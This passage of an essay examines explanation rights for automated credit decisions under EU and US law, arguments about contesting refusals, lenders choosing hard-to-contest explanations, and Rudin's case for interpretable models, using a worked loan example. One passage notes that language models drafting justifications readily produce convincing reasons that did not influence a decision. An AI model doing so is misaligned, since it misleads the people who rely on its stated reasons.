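| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects | meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences; human review; a chance to give her view and contest the decision | applies |
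| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18(8) | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | a clear and comprehensible explanation; human intervention; a chance to give her view; a review of the assessment and the decision | applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | those based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly serious effects | clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | unclear |

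In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender gives it a determining role. The ruling, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, makes it harder for a lender to argue that the GDPR's rules on such decisions do not apply because a loan officer has the last word.

National courts disagreed about how much a company has to explain. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites a Dutch appeal court that required only the weight of each factor across all cases, not the reasons for the individual result. The Court of Justice required more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. That case began when a mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the firm that made the assessment would not properly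 explain it (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

The court ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" also seem to require some faithfulness to the model. Ada's lender would arguably break the rule if it sent her the straight line that her adviser fitted to its scores, because the lender never used that line to make decisions.

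The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer sees. National law may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The credit directive is easier for Ada to use, because automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment. It also requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances, which helps anyone whose record is wrong. Member states had until November 2025 to write the directive into national law.

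The position under the AI Act is less certain. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July. They postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, so it may already apply, but it depends on that chapter's definition of those systems.

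The answer may not matter for Ada. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps a clause that limits Article 86 to cases where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that in credit scoring, the credit directive applies instead of Article 86. The answer could matter more to a job applicant rejected because of a model's output, since the credit directive doesn't cover hiring.

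Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States that refuse an application to state their specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Because the duty is in the statute, a regulator cannot remove it by changing its guidance. For Ada, "late payment on record" and "too much debt" would probably satisfy the Act. Those reasons are true and would lead her to check her record, but she would not learn that the late payment counted only because her debt was above 10 thousand.

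### Why an odd explanation seldom proves a refusal wrong

Legal scholars have often suggested that people could contest a decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. If an explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances, the model has probably made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this reasoning but prove that it leads to a weaker conclusion than the person needs.

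A lender wants to approve people who will repay. It cannot know who they are, so its standard is to approve those whose probability of repaying is above some threshold. A refusal is wrong by that standard if the applicant's true probability, given her true details, is above the threshold. The lender has only an estimate of the probability and a record of the details, and either may be inaccurate.

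They then pair three common-sense rules with the type of explanation most likely to conflict with each.

| Common-sense rule | Conflicting explanation | What the conflict proves, if the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | a counterfactual that is almost identical to the person | the model decides wrongly for someone near the person |
| A change for the better should not lower the estimate | a LIME weight with the wrong sign | the model's probability is wrong for someone near the person |
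| Certain facts are reason enough to approve | an anchor under which people with those facts are refused | the model decides wrongly for someone near the person |

Ada's lender breaks the rule that similar people should get the same decision. A late payer with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 30 and gets the loan, while one with the same income and a debt of 10.1 scores 9.9 and does not. Under this rule, the lender has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake may have been approving the first applicant, and then the second has no claim to a loan.

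Freiesleben and colleagues found a stranger case in a standard German credit dataset. Their model rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. Hardly anyone would defend refusing only the smaller loan, but this doesn't show that the applicant was creditworthy, since the model might have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong to approve the larger one. The researchers had let this decision tree grow without limit, and it was right for only 68% of test cases, so a competent lender's model should produce fewer such cases.

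A LIME weight with the wrong sign is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. Suppose the true probability of repaying equals some measure x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. For x above 0.5, the model estimates the probability as 2 − 2x, which falls as x rises. Someone with x = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The slope has the wrong sign, but both numbers are above 0.5, so the lender is right to approve. The decision is also right for everyone whose x is within 0.1 of this person's. The theorem also requires the LIME surrogate to fit the model closely, because otherwise the wrong sign could come from the surrogate rather than the model.

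An anchor can conflict with a rule about good reasons even if the rule does not cover the person who received the anchor. If a correct rule did cover Ada, the rule and the fact that the lender refused her would be enough to show that the refusal was wrong, and she would not need the anchor for that.

All these results assume that the common-sense rule is right, and often it isn't. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the older one can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes may come from unstable self-employment. When the rule is wrong, a conflict with it proves nothing about the model. Even a fully informative explanation would not solve this, because it would describe how the model treats other applicants, not what the lender should have decided about Ada.

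### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards: incorrect data, facts the model did not use, and equally good models that give different predictions.

Ada's case is strongest when the lender's data about her is wrong. If she proves that the late payment belongs to somebody else, her score rises from 5 to 25 and she passes. To uphold the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its model gives wrong answers even with the right data, which would undermine all its other decisions. But a correction helps her only if it changes the outcome. If the lender's only error had been to record her income as 40 instead of 42, her corrected score would be 7 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that people be able to see the data the lender holds about them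 and query the model with a limited number of corrected inputs.

An ordinary explanation can help Ada decide whether to dispute the record. If she is told "without the late payment, you would have been approved," she knows that proving the record false would be worth the trouble, though this counterfactual does not show that it is false.

Ada may also have evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender's decision may have been correct given the details it had, but wrong once the contract is taken into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that using more of it never leads to more wrong decisions on average. The proof works only if the pass mark is a 50% probability of repayment. With a stricter mark, extra information can make a lender turn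 away more people who would have repaid. Even then, it cannot raise the average cost of the lender's mistakes, provided that the lender uses the information well and has set the pass mark to balance the costs of the two kinds of error.

The lender has no model that includes the contract, so Ada would have to persuade a person that it improves her chances of repaying by enough. The outcome would depend on negotiation.

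The remaining ground for contesting a refusal is that equally good models disagree. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate models by the same process, but they end up with different debt limits. In 30 of them the limit is 15 or higher, so they do not deduct 20 points from Ada and approve her with a score of 25. The other 70 refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the 100 models are wrong about her. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it happened to use, the chance that its process would misjudge her is at least 30%.

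In general, the guaranteed chance of error is the share of models in the minority. It cannot exceed 50%, so the theorem can show that a refusal was close to arbitrary but not that it was probably wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders report this share to each applicant. The models would have to be sampled at random, without regard to the applicant's details, because otherwise the lender could pick models that agree with its decision.

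Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The right to give one's view would cover new facts such as the contract. Under the preamble, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which might cover access to data and reports of disagreement between models. No court in the cases they cite has gone that far. Lenders could object that training many models is expensive and that answering queries might expose their methods. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest would be meaningless without this evidence, and that a company that cannot support that right should perhaps not automate the decision.

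### When the lender picks the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that lenders want to correct their mistakes. To some extent they do, because a lender that turns away a good customer loses the interest she would have paid. But the lender may also want to avoid complaints, lawsuits and the work of reviewing cases.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing from those where they do not. Engineers debugging their own model have reason to choose the most revealing explanation, while a bank that expects a customer to use the explanation against it has reason to choose the one that is hardest to contest.

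The bank can do this without lying, because the same decision usually has many valid explanations. For example, Ada's lender could compute exact Shapley values using any of the three reference applicants below, who all have an income of 50.

| Reference applicant | Income's share | Debt's share | Late payment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 5, no late payment | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Debt of 15, no late payment | −10 | 0 | −20 |
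| Debt of 5, late payment | −10 | −30 | 0 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. A lender that worries about errors in its records could choose the reference applicant with a late payment, and truthfully report that Ada's own late payment contributed nothing to her low score. She would then have no reason to check whether that payment was recorded correctly. With counterfactuals, the lender can similarly influence which change it reports by choosing how to measure distance. Companies can also manipulate post-hoc explanations outright.

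Ada could hardly detect a self-serving choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner could at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to check more than that would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. For example, an examiner who entered Ada's application with and without the late payment would get scores of 5 and 25, whatever explanation the lender had sent her.

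This is a strong objection to letting lenders choose, but it does not apply equally to every explanation. If a regulator fixed the method, the reference applicant and the rules for averaging in advance, the lender would have much less discretion. The procedure for trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case also leaves part of the decision to a court or an authority.

### Which method should a regulator prescribe?

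Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten explanation methods against the AI Act. They read Article 86 as requiring a short, stable explanation that includes every feature that influenced the decision and no others. In their reading, the explanation should also be somewhat resistant to manipulation, but it does not have to cover the model's whole reasoning.

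They rated each method on these properties from 1 to 5, divided the ratings by 5, and averaged them within three groups. SHAP got 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, for an overall score of 0.80. Anchors came second with 0.68. By the same formula, LIME's ratings give it only 0.40, mainly because its explanations vary from run to run and are easy to manipulate.

The ranking depends on the researchers' judgement. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. The ranking held up when they made small changes to the weight of each legal requirement, but they did not vary the ratings. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

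SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is hard to accept. Marques-Silva and colleagues constructed models for which exact Shapley values give a positive share to an irrelevant feature and zero to a relevant one. Two of the three explanations in Ada's table also give zero to a feature that would have changed her result. If a regulator required only "SHAP", the lender could pick any row in the table.

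### Justifying a decision instead of explaining a model

Górski thinks the search for the right technical method is misguided when the explanation is for a consumer. He argues that developers designed these methods for their own needs, and that sending the results to customers creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the company formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use. In earlier studies by Górski and his colleagues, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the software gave them passages with some words highlighted.

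Górski's alternative relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the rules and the argument that connects them, but not to describe which neurons fired or what mood she was in. If she relied on an expert, she cannot simply say that the expert decided the matter. Górski wants a bank that relies on a credit score to justify its decision in the same way.

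A justification for Ada might read: "Our records show a late payment. We refuse applicants who have paid late and owe more than 10 thousand, unless their income exceeds their debt by at least 40 thousand. Yours exceeds it by 25 thousand." Ada could dispute the record, argue that the policy is unreasonable, or point out a mistake in the arithmetic. A list of Shapley values would not give her such definite statements to challenge.

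This standard is attractive, but a justification can persuade without being the real reason. The lender in this example can cite a policy because its model is a short formula. A lender with a large neural network may know only that its model gave Ada a low score, and would have to find reasons afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical explainers, with a layer of logical rules to keep the justifications accurate. Such a system could make the problem worse, because language models readily produce convincing reasons that did not influence a decision.

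Disproving the late payment gains Ada little if the lender can then give a new set of reasons for refusing her. If the lender must instead reverse the refusal, it has good cause to state only reasons it can defend. A court's written reasons matter partly because a higher court can overturn a judgment that rests on bad ones. Górski's proposal would need something similar, and the right to a review in the credit directive may be a start.

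### Explanations and the wish to appeal

An explanation can also affect whether people try to contest a decision. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants gave all their answers on a seven-point scale.

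| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling of being treated with respect, and think courts could use the results to strengthen their legitimacy. Fewer appeals save time and money when the ruling is right, but the same explanation may discourage someone from correcting a wrong one. The reported averages do not separate these cases, and what people say about an imaginary ruling may differ from what they would do after a real one. Even so, a general explanation of how the AI worked, with nothing about the person's own case, reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as a specific one, so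 a lender that wanted fewer complaints might choose to give only a general explanation.

An explanation's effect on respect still has some value. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between letting people contest decisions to correct errors and letting them do so out of respect for their dignity. On the second view, Ada is owed a chance to answer the case against her even if her answer would not change the result. But an explanation that makes her feel respected while drawing her attention away from a false record neither helps her correct the error nor respects her dignity.

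The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a moral right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to the institutions they are subject to and cannot easily avoid, and to pursue those interests within the rules. This requires some understanding of how the institution makes its decisions, but not necessarily a full account of the software.

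Her argument helps defend partial explanations. To start defending herself, Ada needs only a reason to look in the right place, not the lender's formula or proof that the refusal was wrong. By that standard, a plain list of the data the lender used, with "late payment: yes" on it, would help her more than an exact set of Shapley values in which the late payment has a share of zero.

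## Approximation or transparency: the case for models that need no explainer

Ada's lender could answer most of her questions by publishing one line of text. With the formula in hand, she would not need a surrogate, an attribution or a counterfactual. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use models like this from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues as follows:

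1. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs.
3. High-stakes decisions should not rest on an account that may be wrong in the case at hand.
4. On structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income), interpretable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.
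5. People who make such decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is wrong. Rudin adds that even close agreement can mislead. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call most such explanations "summaries of predictions".

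### Wrong or merely incomplete

The first two steps hold for a surrogate meant to cover the whole model. Vidal and Schiffer's method, for example, turns a random forest into a single tree that makes identical predictions, so a lender with such a tree could discard the forest. But an explanation can be true and incomplete. "Score equals income minus debt minus 20" is exact for every late payer with a debt above 10 but doesn't cover other applicants. A counterfactual is exact for one input. Readers may apply such statements too widely.

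The third step depends on who reads the explanation. An engineer can test a wrong explanation and lose only a little time. Rudin grants this in one of her own examples, a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which marked the type of equipment. She thinks even an approximate explanation would have exposed the fault. Ada cannot run such a test, so the third step applies fully to her.

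### The defence from idealisation

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact, yet it explains very well how real gases respond to pressure and heat. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses the idea to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a method such as LIME can offer only rationalisations, because it computes something quite different from the opaque model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their subject and still give people real understanding. In his conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI*, he adds that LIME's distortions can help laypeople by removing unimportant features and making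 the important ones easier to see.

If an explanation can be false and still acceptable, we need a way to tell good distortions from bad ones. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) borrows a test from the philosophy of science, which allows an idealisation to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles, which barely affect a gas at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms, which turn out to be tiny. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use a different law. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but it treated nitrogen from farms as spreading much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

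Ada's adviser fitted one line of each kind. His narrow line leaves out the drop at a debt of 10, which doesn't affect debts between 14 and 16. His wide line spreads the drop over the whole range, although the exact position of the drop determines whether she gets the loan.

The defence therefore works only if readers know where an explanation holds. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, Mittelstadt and colleagues divide the properties of a simplified model into those that match the real thing, those that do not, and those whose match is unknown. The narrow line matches the lender's model for debts above 10 and fails for smaller ones. The adviser does not know how accurate it is for other incomes, because he queried the model only with an income of 40. Anyone who knew all this could use the line safely.

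Few methods show where their explanations hold. An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies, but a list of LIME weights or Shapley values does not show where it stops applying. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations and working out their range. Five years later, Sullivan judged that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often failed her test, and Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, still lists concealed limitations among the ways explanations mislead. Fleisher is right that an approximation can explain. But physicists know when the gas law fails, while people who receive an explanation of a model seldom know when that explanation fails. For very complex models they may never know, because the region where the explanation holds can be arbitrarily small.

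### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's best-known evidence for the fourth step comes from criminal justice. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, learned the following model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
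- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. Clerical mistakes are also less likely with the list. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with three has a 3% chance.

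This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The result shows that a secret model may have no advantage over a public one, which matters to a defendant, but it does not test whether complex learned models are more accurate.

Her other examples give more direct evidence on that. She cites two studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, held a contest to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model (one curve per feature) and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. The four kinds of stroke model that Liu and Yang audited were also about equally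 accurate. Rudin or her collaborators built many of the models in her examples, so results from other groups are especially valuable here.

She also offers a reason to expect such results. Many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory that would explain the pattern, not as a proof that a simple model always exists. Disagreement among models in the set can also give a refused applicant grounds for appeal.

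Even if one exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. CORELS looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

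The engineer also has to pick a suitable form of model. The trees that imitated the lender's rule for applicants without late payments misclassify 12.5% of those applicants with 4 leaves, 6.25% with 8 and about 3.1% with 16. If size means the number of leaves and λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.165, 0.143 and 0.191, so she would choose eight leaves and accept the errors. A weighted sum with two terms would make no errors.

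### What newer benchmarks show

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a continuously updated comparison of models for tabular data, using 51 datasets they selected by hand from 1,053. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can also have terms for pairs of features. With a term for debt and late payment together, an EBM could reproduce the formula of Ada's lender almost exactly.

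TabArena ranks models with Elo ratings, as chess federations rank players. A model rated 400 points above another should do better on 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list 99 entries, including these four:

| Model | Predicting categories | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,845 | 2,144 |
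| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| EBM | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 1,070 | 435 |

A foundation model for tables trains once, usually on artificial tables. A user then gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts new cases without further training. By these ratings, when the task is to predict a category, such as whether a customer will default, CatBoost should beat the EBM on 64% of datasets, and TabPFN-3.5, a foundation model, should beat it on 96%. When the task is to predict a number, the figures are 89% for CatBoost and nearly 100% for TabPFN-3.5. Foundation models also lead the newer, 109-entry standings in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

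Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) report average accuracy on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each.

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
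| CatBoost | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM stayed within 2 percentage points of CatBoost in every test and was marginally ahead in one. Rudin's fourth step therefore still looks about right for additive models against boosted trees, at least for predicting categories, but it does not hold for plain logistic regression in these tests. The foundation models, which did not exist when she wrote, are ahead of both the EBM and CatBoost, and TabICLv2 beat the EBM by 1.4 to 5.1 points. On TabArena-Lite, a lender that chose the EBM would make about 15 more wrong predictions per 1,000.

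Rudin would object that these benchmarks use fixed datasets. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. The large gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. The most accurate final models were simple ones. The benchmarks cannot measure this benefit, but one project does not show how common it is. A company could also use a readable model to clean its data and then deploy an opaque one.

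A particular lender also cannot learn from averages how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. Rudin has proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule suits the current evidence better, because the loss varies from one dataset to the next and can be close to zero.

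### Images and language

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that an opaque model is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. Images are a hard case for this view because single pixels have no meaning that a person could use in a rule. Rudin addresses this with a network that selects typical details during training, such as the head of a blue jay. For a new picture, the network measures how similar each part is to these prototypes and chooses the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The similarities are part of the network's calculation, unlike the colours of a heat map made afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. But a reader still cannot see why the network scores two heads as similar. The concept models of De Santis and colleagues also had an opaque first step, and were 3 to 7 points less accurate than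 the original networks.

For language tasks, nobody has built a readable model that can translate, summarise a medical file or write software as a large language model can, so anyone who needs these abilities has to accept an opaque model. The final decision can still be transparent. A lender could use a language model to extract Ada's income and debt from her bank statements, then apply a short formula to them. Ada could check both the figures and the arithmetic.

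### Readable models that people misread

A simple form makes it possible to understand a model, but does not guarantee that anyone will. RiskSLIM, another of Rudin's programs, produced a scorecard with five items for predicting an arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, which gives a risk of 73.1%. This sum is easy, but Rudin notes that careless methods can produce trees with 200 conditions where five would do, and a judge could not keep 200 in mind. The EBM in the Elo table is also harder to read than a single EBM, because it is a blend of tuned versions, each averaged over eight training runs.

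The features can also be opaque. If Ada's lender replaced her debt with a "stability index" bought from another company, its formula would be just as short but far less clear. Some of the newest models labelled interpretable have a similar weakness. The method of Eisenberg and colleagues came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 in accuracy. It uses the foundation model to find past cases similar to each person's, then fits a linear rule to the foundation model's predictions for those cases. The final score is the sum of the displayed contributions, but these do not show how the person's features affected the choice of similar cases, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced the result.

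*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes only the last layer of a foundation model. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of past outcomes, and a user can see which past cases counted most. The layers that decide which cases are similar remain opaque. Miftachov and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on 55 datasets from the TALENT collection, but Eisenberg and colleagues measured a loss of more than 2 points on 181. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, on two datasets and was slightly worse on three others.

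Correlated inputs can make a model's errors hard to judge even when every feature is clear. A defendant can see that the three-rule list does not use race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets Rudin describes, so someone has to measure how often the list wrongly predicts an arrest for each racial group, which the defendant cannot tell from the rules.

People also make mistakes when they read transparent models. People who saw all the weights of a simple price model were less likely to notice that it had mispriced a flat with three bathrooms than people who had not seen them, and data scientists who studied the charts of an additive model missed most of the planted problems. These results weaken the claim that a transparent model protects people by itself. A reader's mistake is still easier to correct than a false explanation, because a second reader can check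 the same formula and find the mistake.

### Testing instead of explaining

Unlike Rudin, some critics of approximate explanations would keep the opaque model and test it thoroughly. Sullivan counts the philosopher London (2019) among those who consider explanation methods unnecessary. Ghassemi and co-authors (2021), writing about medicine, called explainable AI a "false hope" and recommended careful validation. Fleisher mentions that Krishnan (2020) doubted whether the whole search for interpretability was useful.

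People who accept an opaque model on the strength of its record have a good case. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. People who ask for an explanation often want something else, such as fewer errors or equal treatment, and testers can measure both without knowing how the model works. Tests on new data showed that the Covid X-ray networks were unreliable, and heat maps later helped to show why. Oh and Jin also accept a good record as enough for prediction.

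But a test covers only cases like the ones in it. If 300 randomly chosen cases contain no serious error, the tester can be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of such cases. If one applicant in 500 resembles Ada, however, there is a 55% chance that the 300 cases include no one like her. Conditions can also change after the test. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality figures from a private company's model, which rated the air as good while people found their cars covered in ash. Rudin points out that outsiders will never learn what went wrong.

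Lenders also never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so they cannot fully test their refusals. And if the late payment on Ada's record belongs to somebody else, an excellent test result for the model does not help her, because she needs to know that the lender used that record.

Testing is therefore a better basis than explanation for deciding whether to deploy a model, but it cannot replace reasons for a person the model refuses. An explanation can also suggest which tests to run, as the heat maps did when they highlighted the source tag on the horse photographs.

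### Do people meet the standard set for machines?

The reasons a loan officer gives for a decision may not be his real ones. Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people. In their view, society accepts a judge's reasons without inspecting her brain, so an explanation of a model in similar terms should be enough. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) similarly argues that even scientific research done entirely by people relies on induction, which always carries a risk of error, so some uncertainty about an opaque model's output is no reason to reject it.

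This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to know every detail of a model before trusting it, but it does not answer Rudin, who compares one kind of model with another. If a readable model is just as accurate, the opacity of human brains gives the lender no reason to use an unreadable one.

There are also reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than an official. One prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants that officer sees, but a lender may use one faulty model to judge every applicant. A higher standard is also easier for a model to meet, because a lender can record exactly what the model does and rerun it with different inputs, which nobody can do with a person. Society also has checks on officials and doesn't rely on their word alone. Judges' decisions can be appealed, and managers can question or dismiss a loan officer. If these checks are too weak, that is a reason to strengthen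 them rather than to lower the standard for machines.

If a loan officer had refused Ada, she could have asked him whether the late payment would still matter if she owed less. His manager could then check whether he treated the next applicant consistently with his answer. An approximate explanation would meet the same standard only if the lender let her use the model to answer that question and stood by the result.
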